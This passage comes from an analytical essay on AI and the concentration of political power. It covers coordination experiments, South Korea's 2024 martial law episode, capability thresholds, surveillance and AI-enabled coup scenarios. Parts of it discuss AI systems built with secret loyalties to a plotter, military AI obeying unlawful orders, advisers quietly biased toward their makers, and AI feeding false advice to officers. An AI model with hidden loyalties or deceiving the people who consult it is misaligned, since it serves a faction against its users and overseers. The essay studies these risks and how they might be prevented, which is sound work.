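It also helped to let the two players send each other private, non-binding messages before choosing, saying whether they intended to resist. In the 50-round games, leaders' attempts fell from 67% of rounds to 44%. When both players announced resistance, both followed through in 48% to 70% of cases, depending on the version of the game. When the favoured player did not announce it, joint resistance almost never happened. In standard theory the favoured player's message should make no difference, since that player always gains by not resisting. Cason and Mui suggest that it matters because some people dislike the leader's behaviour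 enough to give up money to stop it, and a message lets them identify themselves.

Letting players write what they liked worked even better, raising the rate of successful joint resistance from 15% to 58% in a later experiment (Cason and Mui, 2015, *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*). The pattern also seems to hold for organisations. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), the leaders' attempts and the resistance were both as frequent when small groups made each decision as when individuals did.

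The participants were students playing for modest sums, and nobody risked prison. But the experiments suggest that defenders should want advisers that help them talk to one another, as well as advisers that analyse the situation for each of them alone. Cason and Mui add that leaders have good reason to make such conversations visible, and they cite China's rule that microblog users must register under their real names. If the president's security service could read what judges and legislators typed to their AI advisers, it could see who was wavering and who was organising.

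### What separate advice leaves out

The same difficulty takes a different form in each institution.

| Defender | What it can do | Why its adviser may counsel waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rule a decree unlawful | Officials may ignore the ruling, and the court's authority would suffer |
| Legislators | Vote against the president or withhold money | A member of the president's party who rebels alone may lose the party's nomination |
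| Officers | Refuse an order | An officer whose colleagues obey may face a court martial |
| Civil servants | Delay or refuse paperwork | The president can replace a few of them easily |
| Journalists | Tell everyone at once what has happened | A newspaper that speaks out alone may lose its licence, and its rivals would gain its readers |

Each piece of advice can be correct for the client who receives it. Each defender also benefits from waiting to see what the others do, but the result is disastrous if they all wait.

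Defenders also need a shared standard for when to act. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can enforce rules without a central authority only if they share a way of deciding what deserves punishment. An institution has to state that standard, and the standard has to be clear, stable, open and general enough for people to rely on. On this view, a constitution matters partly because it lets everyone know what everyone else will treat as a violation. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, similarly explains political institutions as a way of settling on one equilibrium when several are possible.

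Five advisers do not supply such a standard, even if each analyses a doubtful decree expertly. The court's adviser may conclude that the decree is narrowly lawful, while the legislature's concludes that it isn't. A president's adviser would probably recommend decrees on which honest experts disagree. If all the defenders consulted one AI, it could supply the standard, much as it could for officers choosing sides in a coup, but the defenders would then depend on whoever controlled it. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional future in which citizens ask their personal AI advisers about a merger that would concentrate power. Most of the advisers are weaker versions of the merging companies' own models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

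### Plotters need partners too

Plotters face many of the same problems. A president who wants to end the limits on the office needs the help of generals, ministers and party leaders. They are rivals for the rewards, and any of them may inform on the rest. The president's promises to them are as hard to enforce as A's promise to pay B. A far-sighted favoured group would expect the president to turn on it next, as the weaker partner does in the three-faction example. Once A can no longer resist, the president has a strong incentive to take from both groups, and B's payoff in the table falls from 9 to 2.

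The president still has an advantage in an executive coup, because supporters can join one at a time, and the effort they join already has a leader. Defenders often have no one whom all the others will follow. But they have greater numbers, and the law can specify one action for all of them to take at the same time.

### South Korea, December 2024

Shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. A military decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members, at least 151 of 300, demand it. At about 1 a.m., the 190 members present voted unanimously to demand it. Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would comply.

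The constitution had already given the defenders a plan, which was to get enough legislators to the Assembly to pass a vote that the president had to accept. The violation was also unusually clear. South Koreans remembered the martial law of 1980, when soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju, and few could mistake a ban on the legislature for ordinary politics. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast live on his way to the Assembly and asked the public to gather there. Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party, quickly called the declaration wrong, so members of both camps could see that opposition to it would cross party lines.

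The vote could still have failed. Police at the gates kept some members out, and others, including the speaker, climbed the fence. Soldiers broke windows to get into the building while staff blocked the way with furniture. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag people out of the chamber, which Yoon disputed. If 40 fewer members had got in, the vote would have fallen one short. Only 18 of the 108 members of Yoon's party took part, so the vote depended on the 192 seats the opposition had won that spring.

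When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Neither side had superhuman advice, so we can't tell from this case what equal advice would have changed. Such advice would probably have added little to what the legislators already knew. It might have mattered more to the soldiers, who had minutes to judge their orders, and to Yoon, whose adviser could have warned him that the attempt was likely to fail or suggested something less blatant.

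The defenders were less united once the emergency had passed. Impeaching a president requires 200 votes, so the opposition needed eight members of Yoon's party. On 7 December nearly all of that party's members walked out, and the attempt failed because only 195 members voted. Impeachment ballots are secret in South Korea, but anyone could see who had stayed in the chamber, so the walkout exposed potential rebels much as fixed labels did in Cason and Mui's experiment. A week later the party's members stayed to vote, and the motion passed with 204 votes.

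An executive coup that proceeds one appointment at a time rarely gives its opponents an obvious moment to act together. Defenders could try to create one by publicly agreeing in advance to resist a specific act, such as any postponement of an election. But the president's adviser would then have a strong reason to recommend steps that stop just short of that act.

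## Thresholds where a capability matters whatever rivals have

Some capabilities matter whatever a faction's rivals have, because they make an act possible once they pass a threshold. Yoon's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea failed partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that obeyed every order would not have hesitated, even if the National Assembly also had the technology.

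The contest formulas leave thresholds out, because equally weak rivals get the same odds as equally strong ones. To add a threshold, let a be a capability that both sides have equally, T the threshold, and x and y the overall strengths of the president and the legislature. The president's chance of success is then

P = 0 if a < T, and P = x^r / (x^r + y^r) if a ≥ T

With strengths of 2 and 1 and r = 1, the president has no chance until the shared capability reaches T, and a 67% chance from then on. Equal proportional gains still cancel, except when they bring the shared capability up to T.

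Defenders may have their own threshold, D, at which they can reliably block the act. If D is lower than T, they can block it before anyone can attempt it. Suppose instead that T is 40 and D is 60 on some scale, and that all factions have equal capability, which rises by 10 points a year. For two years, any faction can act and none can reliably stop another.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has listed some candidates for such capabilities. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he named four technologies that autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda kept up for years, and strategic advisers, or a "virtual Bismarck". Only the last is purely advice. The others rely mainly on automating work that people would otherwise have to do.

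### Running a state or an army with few people

The need for other people's cooperation limits even strong governments. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Davidson gave the example of the Chinese Communist Party. He said many people in the army would disobey a truly terrible order, and the party works to keep the population content because its strength depends on their labour. He also told Filan about a military government in Ghana that gave up power after discontent spread through much of society.

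AI that could do the work of officials and soldiers would remove this limit. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a company could run the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers by 2030. They also cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could eventually fall from about $18 an hour to less than $1. Both figures assume large technical advances.

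A ruler would need to automate only part of the government. Suppose the ruler needs half of all officials to cooperate with an unlawful policy and only 20% are willing. Replacing 30% of all officials with obedient AI would be enough if the ruler replaced only unwilling officials, and replacing 37.5% would be enough if the ruler chose them at random.

A coup may require even less automation in the army. Davidson told Filan that one could succeed with 10% of military AI systems loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A seemingly cautious rule that these systems should do nothing when the law is unclear would therefore help whoever moved first.

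A legislature with the same technology could not block this, because the machines would belong to the government. It would have to act before the government deployed them. Davidson thinks the people who buy military systems and set up their software are better placed to interfere than commanders in the field. He and his co-authors want rules that bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup and that require military systems to come from several independent providers. Plotters would then be in the weakest-link position, since they would need to control several separate systems.

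Military competition works against these rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts military leaders will conclude that machines should replace human operators because they are faster and possibly cheaper. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, since human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. Similarly, the legislature in the imaginary country would gain more from soldiers who can refuse the president's orders than from its own AI system.

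Automation can also strengthen a state's checks. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), AI might improve record-keeping and coordination and reduce corruption, but the result depends on whether it mainly helps people oversee decisions or replaces those people.

### Persuading people who have no adviser

Two factions with equally persuasive AI can offset each other's messages only among people who hear both sides. Suppose a message moves a listener's opinion by 5 points and opposing messages cancel. If the president reaches 80% of voters and the legislature reaches 40%, independently of each other, then 48% of voters hear only the president and 8% hear only the legislature, so average opinion moves 2 points towards the president. If both sides' messages become twice as persuasive, the shift grows to 4 points.

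The effect of persuasion grows steadily, so persuasion itself may have no sharp threshold. The outcomes it influences often do have one, because a party that gains 2 points may go from losing to winning a majority. Skill at persuasion comes partly from advice about what to say. Its reach comes from automation and from structural resources such as friendly broadcasters. In the experiments on persuasion by text, much of the AI's advantage came from volume.

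80,000 Hours imagines AI lobbying each member of a legislature individually, offering money and expert help with re-election. It also allows that people may already be good at resisting manipulation, and that AI may not persuade much better than humans do. Legislators with good advisers would be harder to mislead, but the advisers could not stop them from accepting the money.

Voters would need advisers too, and giving the factions equal access doesn't give voters any. Even a voter's own adviser may favour the company that built it, perhaps only because nobody checked its training for that bias.

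### Watching a whole population

A security service that spent one hour a month on the messages of each of 50 million people would need more than 300,000 full-time staff, any of whom might refuse to continue or tell a journalist. AI that could read the messages would remove the cost of those staff and the risk of refusal. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers in full, including by enforcing minor laws only against opponents.

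AI may not have to be very good to enable authoritarian practices. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that do so under different political regimes. Their recurring features, which included heavy reliance on automation, the merging of data into central systems, and gaps in oversight, did not depend on highly accurate or advanced AI.

If 5,000 of the 50 million people are organising resistance, and a system is right about 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else, it will flag almost all of the organisers and about 500,000 other people. This would be nearly useless to a government that wanted to arrest only the organisers, but a government content to frighten half a million people could use it at once.

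Equal capability gives rivals little protection here. The legislature could run the same software, but it would not have the state's data, and if it collected such data, it would only add a second source of surveillance. A law that stopped agencies from merging their records would be more useful, if it passed before a president had a reason to veto it.

### Keeping power

A ruler with a 10% yearly chance of losing power has a 4% chance of lasting 30 years. At 1% a year the chance is 74%, and at 0.1% it is 97%. AI might lower the yearly risk by removing several causes of a regime's fall. 80,000 Hours argues that if machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have no force, and AI systems could preserve a dictator's aims after the dictator died. Davidson and colleagues add that a ruler could replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

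Rivals could block this only while they had the capability, and a ruler who controlled the state could take it from them, for example by closing their data centres. Winners outside government might also make a temporary lead last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading country or company could file patents on an unprecedented scale or shape regulation in its favour. Foreign governments would remain rivals unless one country came to dominate them all.

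Holding power seems to need far more automation than seizing it. A tenth of an automated army might be enough for a coup, whereas strikes lose all their force only if machines do nearly all the work. A regime could therefore pass the threshold for seizing power and still fall as Ghana's military government did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly objects that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment also has to explain why corrective mechanisms would fail.

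### More groups that could try

When everyone passes a threshold, more groups can act. If each capable group has an independent 1% yearly chance of a successful attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 9.6% with ten groups and 63% with a hundred. For a hundred groups to pose no more risk than one group at 1%, mutual checking would have to cut each group's chance to about 0.01%.

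Whether it could do so depends on who resists. The table shows the yearly chance that at least one group succeeds, assuming that all groups are equally strong, each makes an attempt in 5% of years, and the ratio formula gives each attempt's chance of success.

| Capable groups | One other group resists | All others resist together, r = 1 | All others resist together, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
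| 10 | 22% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 92% | 4.9% | 0.05% |

If everyone else combines against whoever makes an attempt, extra groups do no harm at r = 1 and make the country much safer at r = 2. If only one opponent resists each attempt, extra groups are disastrous. If defenders wait for one another to act, the country's safety would be somewhere between these cases.

Wide access might also change how often groups try to seize power. 80,000 Hours warns that people who believe everyone else is trying to gain power may try to seize it first. Davidson and colleagues expect many would-be rulers to be opportunists, who act only if they happen to be able to. Giving more people a threshold capability would give more of these opportunists a chance to act.

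Sharing a capability with another group adds someone who might attempt a takeover, but also someone who might stop one. Davidson told Wiblin that if someone inside one AI organisation made its systems secretly loyal to them, a second organisation's systems would probably not share that loyalty, and could refuse to help and stop the takeover. Suppose each organisation has an independent 10% chance of having disloyal systems, which always succeed if nobody stops them. With one organisation, the risk of a takeover is 10%. With two, the chance that at least one has disloyal systems rises to 19%, but the chance that both do is only 1%. Adding the second organisation lowers the total risk if an honest organisation can stop a disloyal one more than half the time. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the risk falls to 2.8%.

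The number of contestants also depends on which capability people share. A small party with a superb adviser still has no army, so sharing advice adds few groups that could seize power. Designs for powerful weapons, or tools that could take over military machines, might let a group act with far fewer resources. 80,000 Hours accepts that limiting dangerous technology to a single actor would reduce the risk of someone using it to make biological weapons, though it thinks there are other ways to manage that risk. The argument about numbers therefore supports Davidson and his co-authors' case for sharing strategy widely and military capabilities narrowly. It does not show that either wide or narrow sharing is safe by itself, a point *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes about wide and concentrated access in general.

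### Detecting a plot

Defenders who could reliably detect plots would have an advantage that plotters could not cancel just by planning equally well. Suppose 50 of an army's 100,000 officers are in a plot. A screening system that recognised only one plotter in ten, independently, would have a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of them. But if it also flagged 1% of innocent officers, investigators would have about 1,000 false leads. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 innocent officers would leave about ten. The threshold for useful detection therefore depends much more on avoiding false alarms than on catching every plotter.

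A president could use the same system to find officers who would refuse an unlawful order. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggested a narrower form of detection, in which AI systems follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people instead of one leader. This would cover only work done by AI systems. Using AI in place of people who might talk would then make a plot harder to hide instead of easier, because a system that always reported plots would be a greater risk than any human recruit.

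Hidden loyalties in the AI itself are harder to find. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data, the code used to train it, and that code's history. The prospect of being caught even years later can deter plotters. Davidson told Filan that if someone kept a copy of a secretly loyal model, a test invented five years later could expose the people who made the model. If such a test has a 20% chance of appearing each year, the secret has a 33% chance of lasting five years.

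None of this helps much against an executive coup, because a president who openly asks for loyal systems has little to hide. In that case, the defenders need enough people who are willing to act on what is already public.

### Whether strategy alone is enough

A sceptic could accept all the thresholds above and still doubt that strategic advice reaches any of them. 80,000 Hours notes that having very good AI doesn't automatically put anyone in charge of important institutions. Davidson partly agrees. He told Filan that a president with a loyal robot army would not need a brilliant strategist, because the strategy would be obvious. He thought it much less clear whether exclusive access to superb planning would be enough without loyal machines.

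The scenarios in the report he wrote with Finnveden and Hadshar offer a test.

| Scenario | What the plotter controls | What strategic advice adds |
|---|---|---|
| A project leader makes military AI secretly loyal | The development of the AI that the army uses | The suggestion to hide the loyalty |
| A president hacks an automated army | Cyber tools that almost nobody else has | Little |
| A company makes its own drones to seize power | Factories, robots and trillions of dollars | Little |
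| A head of state wins landslides, then dissolves the legislature | Public office, surveillance and cyber tools | Messages, alliances and legal arguments |
| Officers make the army believe that a coup has already won | The AI system that most officers consult | The false advice itself |

In every scenario the plotter controls an office, a force or an important system before advice makes much difference. Advice matters most to the head of state, whose landslide election wins depend on having better AI than the opposition. If the opposition had equal access, its campaigns would be just as good, and the head of state's remaining advantages would be the office, the surveillance and the cyber tools. In the officers' scenario, the shared adviser serves the purpose that a captured radio station used to serve in coups.

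Advice can still help someone reach a threshold. Davidson thinks the most obvious use of exclusive strategic advice would be to work out how to get loyal AI systems into the government and the army. In the imaginary country, the legislature's adviser would see the same plan and could warn against it, but the legislature would then have to stop the deployment in time.

Critics can also question whether the scenarios would unfold as written. In one of the report's shorter examples, judges allow a president to automate the government, and in the story of the project leader, no outside organisation could detect the hidden loyalties. Both assume that the checks fail, which, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, needs explaining. The scenarios are illustrations, so this doesn't refute them, but they give little idea of how likely such failures are.

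80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power might stay distributed. AI's abilities may level off, automated research may not give any developer a lasting lead, and governments and voters may respond in time. People who fear that AI might pursue aims of its own may also hesitate to use it to seize power. Filan argued that a company able to build secret loyalties into its AI should worry that the AI was hiding different ones. Davidson replied that the company might have good evidence that it wasn't, and that companies may deploy AI widely anyway because they don't worry much about the danger. But he accepted that those who do worry would have a reason to hold back.

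Davidson sees technical obstacles for companies too. An automated army would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, and contractors or weaker AI systems might notice flaws in their designs. He cannot think of a weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup itself, and attributes this to armies having several suppliers and needing soldiers to use the weapons. He expects AI to weaken both protections.

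*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a forum post, applies the hacking scenario to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In that scenario, plotters must be able to break into many military systems at once, and the army must already depend on machines that can fight without people. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that armies did not yet depend on such machines. If hacking tools become strong enough before that changes, governments can use them to find and repair weaknesses before automating their forces. If a war leads governments to automate first, their machines may already contain weaknesses when the tools arrive.
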